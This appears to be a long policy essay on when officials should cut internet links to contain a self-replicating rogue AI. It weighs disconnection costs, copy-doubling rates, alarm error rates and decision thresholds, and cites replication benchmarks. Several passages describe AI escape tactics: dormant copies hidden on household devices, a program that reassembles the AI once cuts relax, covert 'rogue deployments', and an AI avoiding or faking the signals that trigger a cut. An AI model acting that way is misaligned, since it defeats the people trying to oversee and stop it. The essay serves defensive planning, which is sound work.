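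The assumption about electricity may be the most likely to fail. Digital Impact Lab reports that in September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink's satellite service spread widely, the government would have to cut the electricity in a crisis instead. Officials trying to stop a rogue AI that has satellite links might also decide to cut the power, and the losses would then be far larger than any in the table.

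### Why the cost does not simply grow with time

The cost of a disconnection does not necessarily rise in proportion to its length. In the high case, an hour offline costs nearly a fifth as much as a day, because most of the hour's loss comes from restarting. The range for an hour is so wide because it depends on how smoothly the restart goes. If everything came back at once, the cut would be a nuisance, but if it caused half a day of confusion, it could cost tens of billions of dollars.

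The harm from a disconnection can also grow faster than its length. A shop may have a few days of food and a hospital a few days of common drugs, but both reorder over the internet. A firm can pay its staff late once, but after several weeks it may have to dismiss them, and that loss continues after the connection returns. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe, and recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies to withstand containment itself. These preparations would reduce the harm equally whether the disconnection was mistaken or correct.

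Restarting is slow partly for technical reasons. Operators cannot bring every network back at once without risking a surge of traffic and routing updates like those that followed the CenturyLink and Facebook failures. They must also coordinate the restart without the internet. On 26 May, when Iran began to restore access, traffic peaked at only 40 per cent of the year's highest level, according to Cloudflare (2026). Iran's government was still restricting access, so the low peak reflects political caution as well as technical limits.

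Caution would be a bigger obstacle to reconnecting after a rogue AI alarm. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the links return. Officials who took the warning seriously would want a search for such copies before reconnecting. The search would find nothing if the alarm had been false, but also if the copies were well hidden. A disconnection planned for an hour could therefore last for days.

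## What delay would cost

A government that waits for better evidence may avoid a mistaken disconnection, but a real rogue AI could keep copying itself in the meantime. The damage from waiting depends mostly on how quickly the number of copies doubles. An hour of checking would have been far too long against the fastest worm of the early 2000s, but it would hardly matter against an AI that doubles every few days.

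### How copies multiply

Suppose that each copy makes new ones at a steady rate and that plenty of suitable machines remain. If there are N₀ copies now and the number doubles every d hours, the number after t hours is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A delay of D hours therefore multiplies the copies by 2^(D/d). If officials find 100 copies of an AI that doubles every day and wait three days, they will have 800 to remove.

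| Doubling time | After an hour's delay | After a day's delay | After a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 minutes | 3 times as many copies | Full spread | Full spread |
| 1 hour | 2 times as many | Full spread | Full spread |
| 1 day | 3 per cent more | 2 times as many | 128 times as many |
| 3 days | 1 per cent more | 26 per cent more | 5 times as many |

"Full spread" means that the AI has run out of suitable machines. Growth slows well before then, because more and more attempts reach machines that already have a copy. With K suitable machines, the formula becomes:

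N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here is how that works out for 100 copies that double every day at first, with 100,000 suitable machines:

| Day | Copies | Extra copies if officials wait one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 51,000 | 17,000 |
| 15 | 97,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 99,900 | 50 |

A day's delay adds the most copies around day 10, when the AI has reached half the machines. Both formulas assume that nobody is removing copies. If defenders are removing them, the number of copies keeps growing only while each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it.

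### Slammer and NotPetya

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had released a patch for about six months earlier. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would lead to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it took about ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic clogged the networks. The Code Red worm of 2001 spread much more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes.

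Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Blocking was unusually safe because few important services used the same channel. If Slammer had used the channel that carries web pages or DNS lookups, Moore and colleagues think blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. They concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast.

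Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, is a better guide to cost because it destroyed data. Attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the American and British governments later linked them to Russia's military. It spread mainly inside company networks and took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in about 45 seconds. Within hours it crippled multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

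The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Its staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then the worm had done most of its damage. Maersk could rebuild its directory of users and access rights only because one server in Ghana still had a copy. A power cut had taken that server offline before the worm arrived.

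Maersk's loss was about $6,000 per machine, much of it from lost business. At that rate, 100,000 infected machines would cost about $600 million. Even the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya is near the low end of the estimated cost of a one-day global disconnection, $8 billion to $150 billion. Damage on this scale would therefore rarely justify a global cut, even one that prevented all of it. The case for a global cut depends on the AI doing something much worse, such as killing large numbers of people. Smaller cuts are easier to justify, since Maersk would have accepted a day offline to avoid losing $300 million.

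### Why an AI would probably spread more slowly

The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte message. One of the models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours. The receiving machine would also need powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have.

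Several things could make up for this. Data centres have much faster connections, and an AI that started from thousands of machines would need fewer doublings. Smaller models are improving quickly and run on cheaper hardware. An AI might also rent computing power instead of stealing it. Slammer relied on one flaw, which a single patch fixed, whereas an AI could look for another. It could also keep its model on a few powerful machines and spread a small conventional worm everywhere else. That worm could move as fast as Slammer, but defenders would then need to find only a few machines to stop the AI itself.

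Defenders can also look for large transfers and busy processors. However, AI companies move large files all the time, so a monitor that treated every large transfer as a rogue AI would raise many false alarms.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

By 2025 AI systems could perform many of the separate steps involved in copying themselves. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke self-copying into component skills and built tests for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run 11 of these tests on successive models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were good at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and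 keep their access. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had not seen a model spontaneously try to copy itself.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, reported that models could complete the whole sequence under easy conditions. They asked each model to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working AI there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81 per cent. Anthropic keeps its models' files on its own systems, so the researchers gave both Claude models the files of a publicly available model to install instead of their own. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small public model, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts.

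These percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drops from 33 per cent to 15. Refusals are weak protection, though, because anyone can retrain a public model to stop refusing.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. That is about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept copying at that rate, one copy would become more than 100 million within a day, far more than the number of suitable machines it could plausibly break into. The researchers had supplied servers without normal defences and told each copy where to find the next one. They think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory, so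 the real doubling time would be much longer than an hour.

The newest evidence is about cheap household devices, which are far more common than servers with graphics processors. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across smart ovens and television boxes. In their tests, one small model got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete a simplified version of the process from start to finish. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will be able to do this too by the end of 2026.

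Zhou and Freeman expect such an AI to take days to double, which would give officials time to check an alarm. They also expect it to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises making devices harder to infect but also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

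An AI also needs a reason to spread, unless a person starts the spread. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing. Starting one inside a company is much easier than surviving outside it. No one has measured the doubling time of an AI on the real internet, so officials facing a first alarm would have to guess it.

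### A week spent finding out who did it

In all four runs of RAND's 2025 exercise, which Smith and colleagues call "Robot Insurgency", the players lost a week of game time before they learned that AI agents were behind the attack.

A wrong guess about the culprit during that week would probably have been hard to undo. If the players had blamed China and mobilised around Taiwan, China would have had little reason to help them against a rogue AI later. Smith and colleagues report that blaming terrorists would have called for a different response, a broad coalition that ideally included China.

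If an AI doubled every three days, a week's delay would leave about five times as many copies. If it doubled every hour, it would finish spreading within the first day or two. By the second round of the game, the AI had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise can't show how long attribution would take, because its designers chose the delay. But a week is plausible, since OpenAI needed about that long after the July 2026 break-in to learn that its own models were responsible.

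Some steps could be taken before the culprit was identified. Besides isolating suspect data centres, the players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. These steps could slow a rogue AI during the investigation, and would do little diplomatic harm if the culprit turned out to be someone else.

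### When waiting costs little

Once an AI has reached nearly every machine it can use, waiting another day barely changes the number of copies. In the example above, waiting from day 20 to day 21 adds about 50 copies to almost 100,000. Disconnection at that stage could still stop the copies from doing further damage or receiving instructions, so delay does little harm only if spreading was the main danger.

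If a cut takes effect slowly, how much a delay in ordering it matters depends on the AI's doubling time. Disabling the root servers, for example, would take about a day to stop most DNS lookups. An AI that doubled every hour would probably have spread everywhere by then, so ordering the measure an hour later would make no difference. If the AI doubled every three days, a slow cut could still catch it early, and an hour's delay would matter about as much as it would for an instant cut.

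Waiting also does less harm when the cut would be only partly effective. If officials permanently remove a share s of the copies, they set the AI back by log₂(1/(1 − s)) doubling times. Removing 90 per cent sets it back by 3.3 doublings, but removing half sets it back by only one, which is one hour for an AI that doubles every hour. A cut that only isolates copies temporarily may gain even less time, because they could start spreading again when the links return.

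### Is there an early window?

Counting copies may understate the value of acting early, because defenders may be able to remove every copy only in the first hours or days. Air and colleagues warn that there is no single off switch once an AI has left the machines it started on. Some definitions of loss of control include having no clear way to regain it, though Stix and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for AI companies does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible.

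Early action could matter because the chance of removing every copy falls quickly as copies multiply. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of missing any given copy, independently of the others, their chance of removing all N copies is 0.99^N. With 100 copies, that is 37 per cent. If the number of copies doubles daily, one day's delay adds 100 copies and lowers the chance to 13 per cent, a fall of nearly two-thirds. After three doublings, it is about 0.03 per cent.

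The real decline would probably be less steep, because the misses would not be independent. A search method that finds one copy will often find the rest, and a method with a blind spot may miss many of them even on the first day. A few surviving copies are not always a disaster. The Conficker worm of 2008 was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later, and the internet kept working. Delay matters most if the AI could use the time to gain money, computing power or better ways of hiding, which Conficker could not do.

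Officials would also have their weakest evidence during this window, since 100 copies leave far fewer traces than 50,000. But 100 copies might occupy only a few data centres, and isolating those would cost a tiny fraction as much as a global disconnection. The early-window argument is a good reason to make small cuts quickly, but a much weaker reason to rush into a global one. By the time the copies are so widespread that only a worldwide cut could reach them, it is probably too late to remove them all.

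## Setting the trigger from error rates and the two costs

Officials who can estimate both costs can also work out how sure they need to be before they cut. Let p be the probability that a rogue AI is really spreading. C is the cost of a mistaken cut, and B is the net loss that a justified cut averts, after subtracting the harm the cut itself does. Cutting has an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C, so the gain is larger when:

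p > C ÷ (C + B)

The right-hand side is the trigger threshold. If a mistaken cut does as much harm as a justified one prevents, officials should cut only when a real event is more likely than not. If a justified cut prevents nine times as much harm as a mistaken one causes, they should cut whenever the probability of a real event is above 10 per cent.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies a similar rule to automated systems that must either act or refer a problem upwards, and calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". An error rate that is acceptable for one response may be far too high for another.

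*RESCUE* (2026), a small example from robotics, tested monitors that stop a robot and restart its task when it seems to be failing. One monitor was set to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts, but raised them in 7.25 per cent of new successful attempts. For each completed task, acting on its alarms was worse than never intervening by about 8 per cent of the cost of a restart.

When a response would do little harm if mistaken, a much weaker signal is enough to trigger it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that governments start coordinating as soon as a developer loses control of a model or someone copies its files out, before anyone has confirmed harm. They criticise California's SB 53, under which a theft of model files counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Waiting for such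 harm would be like setting a threshold close to 100 per cent for a response that may be little more than a round of telephone calls.

### A cut that only partly works

Let L be the loss a rogue AI would cause if nobody acted, and f the share of that loss a cut would prevent. If the cut costs C whether or not the AI exists, then B = fL − C, and the threshold simplifies to C ÷ (fL). The table uses C = $100 billion and L = $1.1 trillion.

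| Share of the loss averted | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,000 billion | 9.1 per cent |
| Half | $450 billion | 18 per cent |
| A quarter | $175 billion | 36 per cent |
| A tenth | $10 billion | 91 per cent |

Officials should not make the cut if it averts less than about 9 per cent of the loss, even when they are certain the AI is real. *Threshold analysis* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) similarly extends the medical rule to treatments that sometimes fail. The lower rows probably describe a worldwide shutdown better than the top row, since Vermeer expects even the best available methods to work only partly.

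Cutting off the wrong network has the same effect. If an otherwise fully effective cut misses its target one time in five, the threshold rises from 9.1 to 11.4 per cent.

Preparing essential supplies has the opposite effect, and Gruetzemacher argues that it would make officials more willing to authorise a shutdown. Halving C to $50 billion would lower the threshold for a fully effective shutdown to 4.5 per cent.

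### One alarm

Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting to spread on any given day. An alarm detects 95 per cent of these events and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other days. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, officials should expect 0.95 real alarms and about 10 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 0.95 ÷ 10.95, or about 8.7 per cent, and a false alarm occurs about every 2.7 years.

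With C at $100 billion and B at $1 trillion, the threshold is 9.1 per cent, so one alarm does not justify the cut, even though it raises the probability of a real event almost 870-fold.

Even with such an accurate alarm, most alarms would be false because the real event is so rare. Many people would overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in systems for detecting computer intruders, and the same is true here. Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16 per cent.

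One false alarm in 1,000 days is also a demanding standard. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a system that checks 100,000 channels every second. Keeping chance alerts to one every ten days would require a false-alarm probability of at most about 1 in 86 billion per check. Keeping them to one every 1,000 days would require a probability 100 times smaller. Very strict alarm thresholds can also make the system miss faults that develop slowly.

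Existing monitors fall well short of this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly flagged the activity they were designed to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason.

*StepShield* (2026) measured monitors for AI agents. The best one caught 95.4 per cent of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the others. About 60 per cent of its alerts were real, but only because rogue cases were as common as 8.1 per cent of the test set. At the same error rates, if 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, about 1 alert in 600 would be real.

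### A second check

Suppose officials run a second check after every alarm. It confirms 90 per cent of real events and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first alarm's. If it confirms the alarm, the probability of a real event rises to about 81 per cent, far above the threshold. But officials now miss 14.5 per cent of real events instead of 5 per cent, because the two systems together detect only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of them.

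The check is much less useful if it relies on the same data as the alarm, because a faulty data feed that sets off the alarm will often lead the check to confirm it. If the check still confirms 90 per cent of real events but also confirms half of all false alarms, a confirmation raises the probability that the event is real to only about 15 per cent.

| When officials cut | Chance that the event is real | Mistaken cuts | Real events missed | Average net result |
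|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the first alarm | 8.7 per cent | Every 2.7 years | 5 per cent | Loses $2 billion a year |
| After an independent check | 81 per cent | Every 137 years | 14.5 per cent | Gains $30 billion a year |
| After a check that shares a data feed | 15 per cent | Every 5.5 years | 14.5 per cent | Gains $13 billion a year |

Even the poor check is better than none in this example, and 15 per cent is still above the threshold. But officials who wrongly think the check is independent will believe they are 81 per cent sure. If the cut would avert only half the loss, the threshold rises to 18 per cent, and those officials will confidently make a cut that 15 per cent does not justify.

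Officials could learn how independent the check is by counting how many false alarms it passes, but five false alarms would take about 14 years to arrive. By then, a check that passes half of them would almost certainly have let at least one through, while a check that passes 2 per cent would probably have stopped all five. Officials could find out sooner by feeding deliberate faults into the system during drills.

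### When to wait for more evidence

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave doctors two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat at once above the higher one.

In the example, if the independent check were free and immediate, officials should use it when the probability is between about 0.2 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent they should cut without checking, because the check misses one real event in ten and a wrong all-clear would do so much damage. If waiting for the check would lose half of B, they should cut at once above 15 per cent. At 8.7 per cent they should check first in either case.

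Evidence about a rogue AI would probably arrive piece by piece. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same problem on company networks, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general rule for when to stop waiting, which TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* sets out. For each new piece of evidence, officials ask how many times more probable it is if the AI is real than if it is not. They multiply these ratios together to get Λ, and they keep waiting as long as:

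β ÷ (1 − α) < Λ < (1 − β) ÷ α

Here they accept a chance α of cutting when there is no AI, and a chance β of standing down when there is one. They cut if Λ reaches the upper limit and stand down if it reaches the lower one.

With α at 2 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the limits are about 0.1 and 45. If each supporting report is three times as probable when the AI is real, and each contrary report is three times as probable when it is not, then four supporting reports in a row are enough to cut and three contrary reports in a row are enough to stand down. These counts assume that the reports are independent.

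Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. But if an AI is multiplying, the time those observations take matters more than their number. Suppose the AI's spread halves B every day. The threshold then rises from 9.1 per cent to 17 per cent after one day, 29 per cent after two and 44 per cent after three. The required odds double each day, so the evidence has to become twice as strong each day to keep up. It might, since more copies leave more traces, but officials who wait for near-certainty may get it only when the cut is no longer worth making.

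### Does the risk of extinction justify acting on any alarm?

Some people would object to these calculations because a rogue AI might kill everyone. B would then be so large that the threshold would be almost zero, and any alarm would justify a cut. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) makes a milder version of this argument, that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make leaders treat loss of control as a security priority. Making something a priority costs far less than cutting off the internet, so this argument does not settle when to cut.

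The stronger argument does not need infinite values. American agencies value preventing one death at $13 million, which makes the lives of eight billion people worth about $100,000 trillion. With C at $100 billion, the threshold is about one in a million. If every real event threatened extinction, this threshold would justify too many shutdowns. On a day with no alarm, the chance that the alarm has missed a real event is about five in a million, so officials would have to cut the internet on those days too.

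A defender of the argument can avoid this by supposing that only 1 real event in 1,000 would lead to extinction. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 11,500 when there is an alarm, far above one in a million, and well below one in a million on a day without an alarm. This version is coherent, and it would have officials cut on every alarm.

On the figures above, mistaken internet cuts would cost about $37 billion a year, or 0.03 per cent of world output. That is a small price for preventing extinction, so the financial cost of repeated false alarms does not defeat the argument on its own.

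A more serious problem is that governments might abolish the system after one mistaken cut. The first alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being false, so the system would then probably be gone before a real event occurred. The independent check lowers the chance of a false first alarm to 19 per cent. Governments might tolerate very brief cuts, as investors tolerate trading halts, but a brief cut may also do less to stop the AI.

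The decision also depends on whether the cut would work, which critics can doubt, especially against an AI capable of killing everyone. Suppose a cut had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the extinction. The threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000, well above the 1 in 11,500 chance that an alarm signals such an event, so officials should not cut. If the cut had a 1 in 100 chance of working, the threshold would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the decision would be close. Nobody can estimate the effect of an internet shutdown on such an AI precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the objection is not decisive.

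The best reply is that the cut might make extinction more likely. Vermeer raises this concern about nuclear detonations in space, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike. People would also lose computers and power they needed to fight the AI. Someone who counts a tiny chance of extinction as a reason to act must also count the chance that acting would cause it.

Suppose a cut lowers the chance of extinction by q if the alarm is real and raises it by r if the alarm is false. When extinction outweighs everything else, the value placed on human survival cancels out and the threshold becomes r ÷ (r + q). If q is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is again 9.1 per cent.

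A defender can fairly answer that r must be much smaller for an internet cut than for nuclear detonations. If r were 1 in a million and q were 1 in 100, the threshold would be 1 in 10,000. But q must be averaged over all real events, including the many that would never have threatened extinction, where a cut would not reduce that risk. If only 1 real event in 1,000 is so dangerous, q falls to 1 in 100,000 and the threshold returns to about 9 per cent.

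Philosophers have also questioned whether tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes should determine decisions. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, someone demands resources and threatens an astronomical punishment. The victim barely believes the threat but gives in because the expected loss is so large. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

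In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes that people are required to choose one option over another only when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. When people are uncertain enough about the rest of the world, this rule agrees with most ordinary expected-value reasoning, but it lets them refuse a gamble that depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme payoff.

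This objection is strong against a threshold of one in a million but much weaker against a well-supported alarm. People sensibly insure themselves against risks of 1 in 11,500. The possibility of extinction is therefore a good reason to act on weaker evidence than a threat to property would require, but only if there is some evidence that this particular AI could cause extinction and that cutting the internet would hinder it.

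### Nobody knows the base rate

The example assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real event each day. The answer depends heavily on this figure, but nobody has any record from which to estimate it.

| Daily chance of a real event | Average gap between events | Chance an alarm is real | After an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years | 49 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 8.7 per cent | 81 per cent |
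| 1 in 100,000 | 270 years | 0.9 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 0.1 per cent | 4 per cent |

The first alarm in the example fell just short of the threshold, but it would have passed if the daily chance had been 1 in 9,000. In practice, no one could distinguish that rate from the one in the example, so a rule that depends on the difference would be falsely precise. The independent check is more robust, because an alarm that passes it clears the 9.1 per cent threshold in every row except the last.

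Even after ten years without an incident, officials could be fairly confident only that the daily chance of one had been below about 1 in 1,200, and that assumes they had not missed any. AI systems are also changing too fast for one year's rate to be a reliable guide to the next year's.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers worrying behaviour seen only in research, and level 5 means that control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The scale would help officials describe evidence consistently, but they would still have to judge how likely a rogue AI was at each level.

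Gruetzemacher suggests in a footnote that catastrophic events may often be much easier to detect and verify than smaller ones. If so, officials could rely less on the base rate, because strong evidence can outweigh a poor estimate of it. The suggestion is plausible once an AI is doing visible damage, but less so in the first hours.

### Alarms that somebody stages

The example also treats false alarms as accidents. A hostile state might stage one to make a rival cut off its own networks, and a rogue AI might do so to send investigators to the wrong place.

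Suppose someone stages one alarm a year, with forged evidence that passes the second check nine times in ten. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real then falls from 81 per cent to about 3 per cent. The check's 2 per cent error rate still holds for accidental alarms, but not for evidence forged to fool it. A very low threshold would make this worse, because a forger would need less evidence to cause a shutdown.

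Staff often respond to false alarms by adding exceptions that make a detector ignore a harmless program, and an attacker can exploit these too. In the collection of detection rules that *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined, 64.1 per cent of the exceptions based on a file's location or name relied on the filename alone. An attacker could use one of these to evade the detector by giving a malicious file the same name.

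### What false warnings do to trust

A false alarm may also make people slower to respond to the next one. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue so many of them. In one five-year period, 74 per cent were false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Earlier warnings saved lives, and their effect was about as large as that of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties merely by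 accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse.

Forecasters later cut false alarms anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their warning threshold without becoming more skilful, so they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

Other evidence makes the effect of false alarms less certain. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which seem a better guide than people's reports of their own behaviour,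 but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their data did not capture.

People can also tire of warnings for reasons other than inaccuracy. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent to smartphones. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that people's responses prevented 35 to 45 per cent of casualties. But people responded less as the war went on, and the alerts' accuracy did not explain the decline. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided 8 to 15 per cent of later casualties.

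A mistaken internet shutdown would be far more memorable than a false tornado warning. A closer comparison may be the dam-failure siren in Carnation, Washington. After several false alarms, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The engineers who carry out a network cut might react in the same way. Suppose a mistaken cut made carriers so hesitant that the next justified cut averted a fifth less damage, a loss of $200 billion. A one in ten chance of a real event before they recovered their confidence would then add $20 billion to C and raise the threshold from 9.1 to 10.7 per cent. The increase is modest, but a government that depends on voluntary cooperation could lose much more than a fifth of the benefit.

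Officials may be able to limit the damage by admitting how uncertain they are. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, which found that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that gave a probability. A carrier told there is a 15 per cent chance of a rogue AI may be reluctant to cut its network, but it will have less reason to feel deceived if the alarm is false.

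## What the cases imply for the design of a playbook

A playbook should help officials avoid mistakes and limit the damage from those they will make anyway. The cases differ greatly in how soon somebody found the error and how hard it was to undo.

| Case | Source of the error | Time to discover it | Who could cancel | Could they undo it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data on the live display | 1 to 6 minutes | Duty officers | Yes, by recalling aircraft | A diplomatic quarrel |
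| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip | Minutes, though the alert lasted half an hour | Duty officers | Yes, by stopping engines | Very little |
| YouTube, 2008 | A domestic block that leaked abroad | 80 minutes before YouTube reacted | Pakistan Telecom or its carrier | Yes, by withdrawing a route | Over 2 hours without YouTube |
| China's circuit breaker, 2016 | A badly designed rule | 4 trading days | The regulator | Only for later days | Not measured |
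| Rogers, 2022 | A missing filter | About 14 hours | Rogers' engineers | Yes, after 26 hours | 12 million customers offline, failed emergency calls |
| NYSE, January 2023 | A backup system left running | 39 minutes after opening | NYSE | Mostly, by cancelling trades | Over $5.77 million in claims |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update | At most 78 minutes | CrowdStrike, but customers had to repair each machine | Slowly, over ten days or more | At least $5.4 billion |
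| Piracy Shield, since 2024 | Blocks on shared or reused addresses | Often months | AGCOM | Yes, if the victim finds out | At least 1,175 unrelated websites |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Staff dismissed a real alarm | 23 days | OpenAI's staff | No | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Disputed evidence | Still disputed | The Commerce Department | Yes, after 18 days | Not measured |

A mistake can be found quickly and still take a long time to repair, as it did for CrowdStrike's customers. NORAD's officers found their errors fastest because they had a second source of data. Mistakes took longest to discover where victims could not tell who had harmed them, as in Italy, or where staff trusted an explanation they already had, as at OpenAI. These are well-known cases, so the damage was probably greater than a typical error causes.

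### Where the comparisons break down

A government writing this playbook would have no long record of alarms to learn from. NORAD's officers held thousands of display conferences, so they knew what an ordinary false alarm looked like. The first serious alarm about a rogue AI would reach people who had never handled one. Exercises help, but their designers decide what the alarm looks like.

An AI could change its behaviour when it is caught, unlike a faulty chip. The closest case is that of the illegal streamers in Italy, who could move to new addresses. An AI might also learn which signals trigger a cut, and then avoid them or deliberately produce them somewhere else.

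Facebook, NYSE and OpenAI could correct their own errors because they ran the systems that had failed. Cutting connections across many networks would require many carriers to act, and so would restoring them. The YouTube outage was a little closer to that situation, and it lasted more than two hours even though a single carrier could end it.

Restoration would also be slower, because officials would first want to know that no dormant copies remain. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could split its files among household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. The program would reassemble the AI when reports suggested that officials were relaxing the cut. This scenario is speculative, but it would be very hard to rule out.

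A playbook can therefore borrow design features from these cases, but not their error rates.

### Start small and confirm before going further

A playbook could let staff stop a test, or let a regulator isolate one data centre, on evidence too weak to justify anything larger, just as SAC could start its bombers' engines on a weak warning. One reason to take such steps quickly is that, according to Gruetzemacher, there may be a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify.

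Escalating in steps takes time and warns the AI of what comes next. There may also be few useful middle steps. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many copies of the AI, so officials would rarely need to shut down just two or three data centres. They might have to go from shutting down one building to shutting down a whole cloud region, and a playbook should let them skip steps when the evidence is strong.

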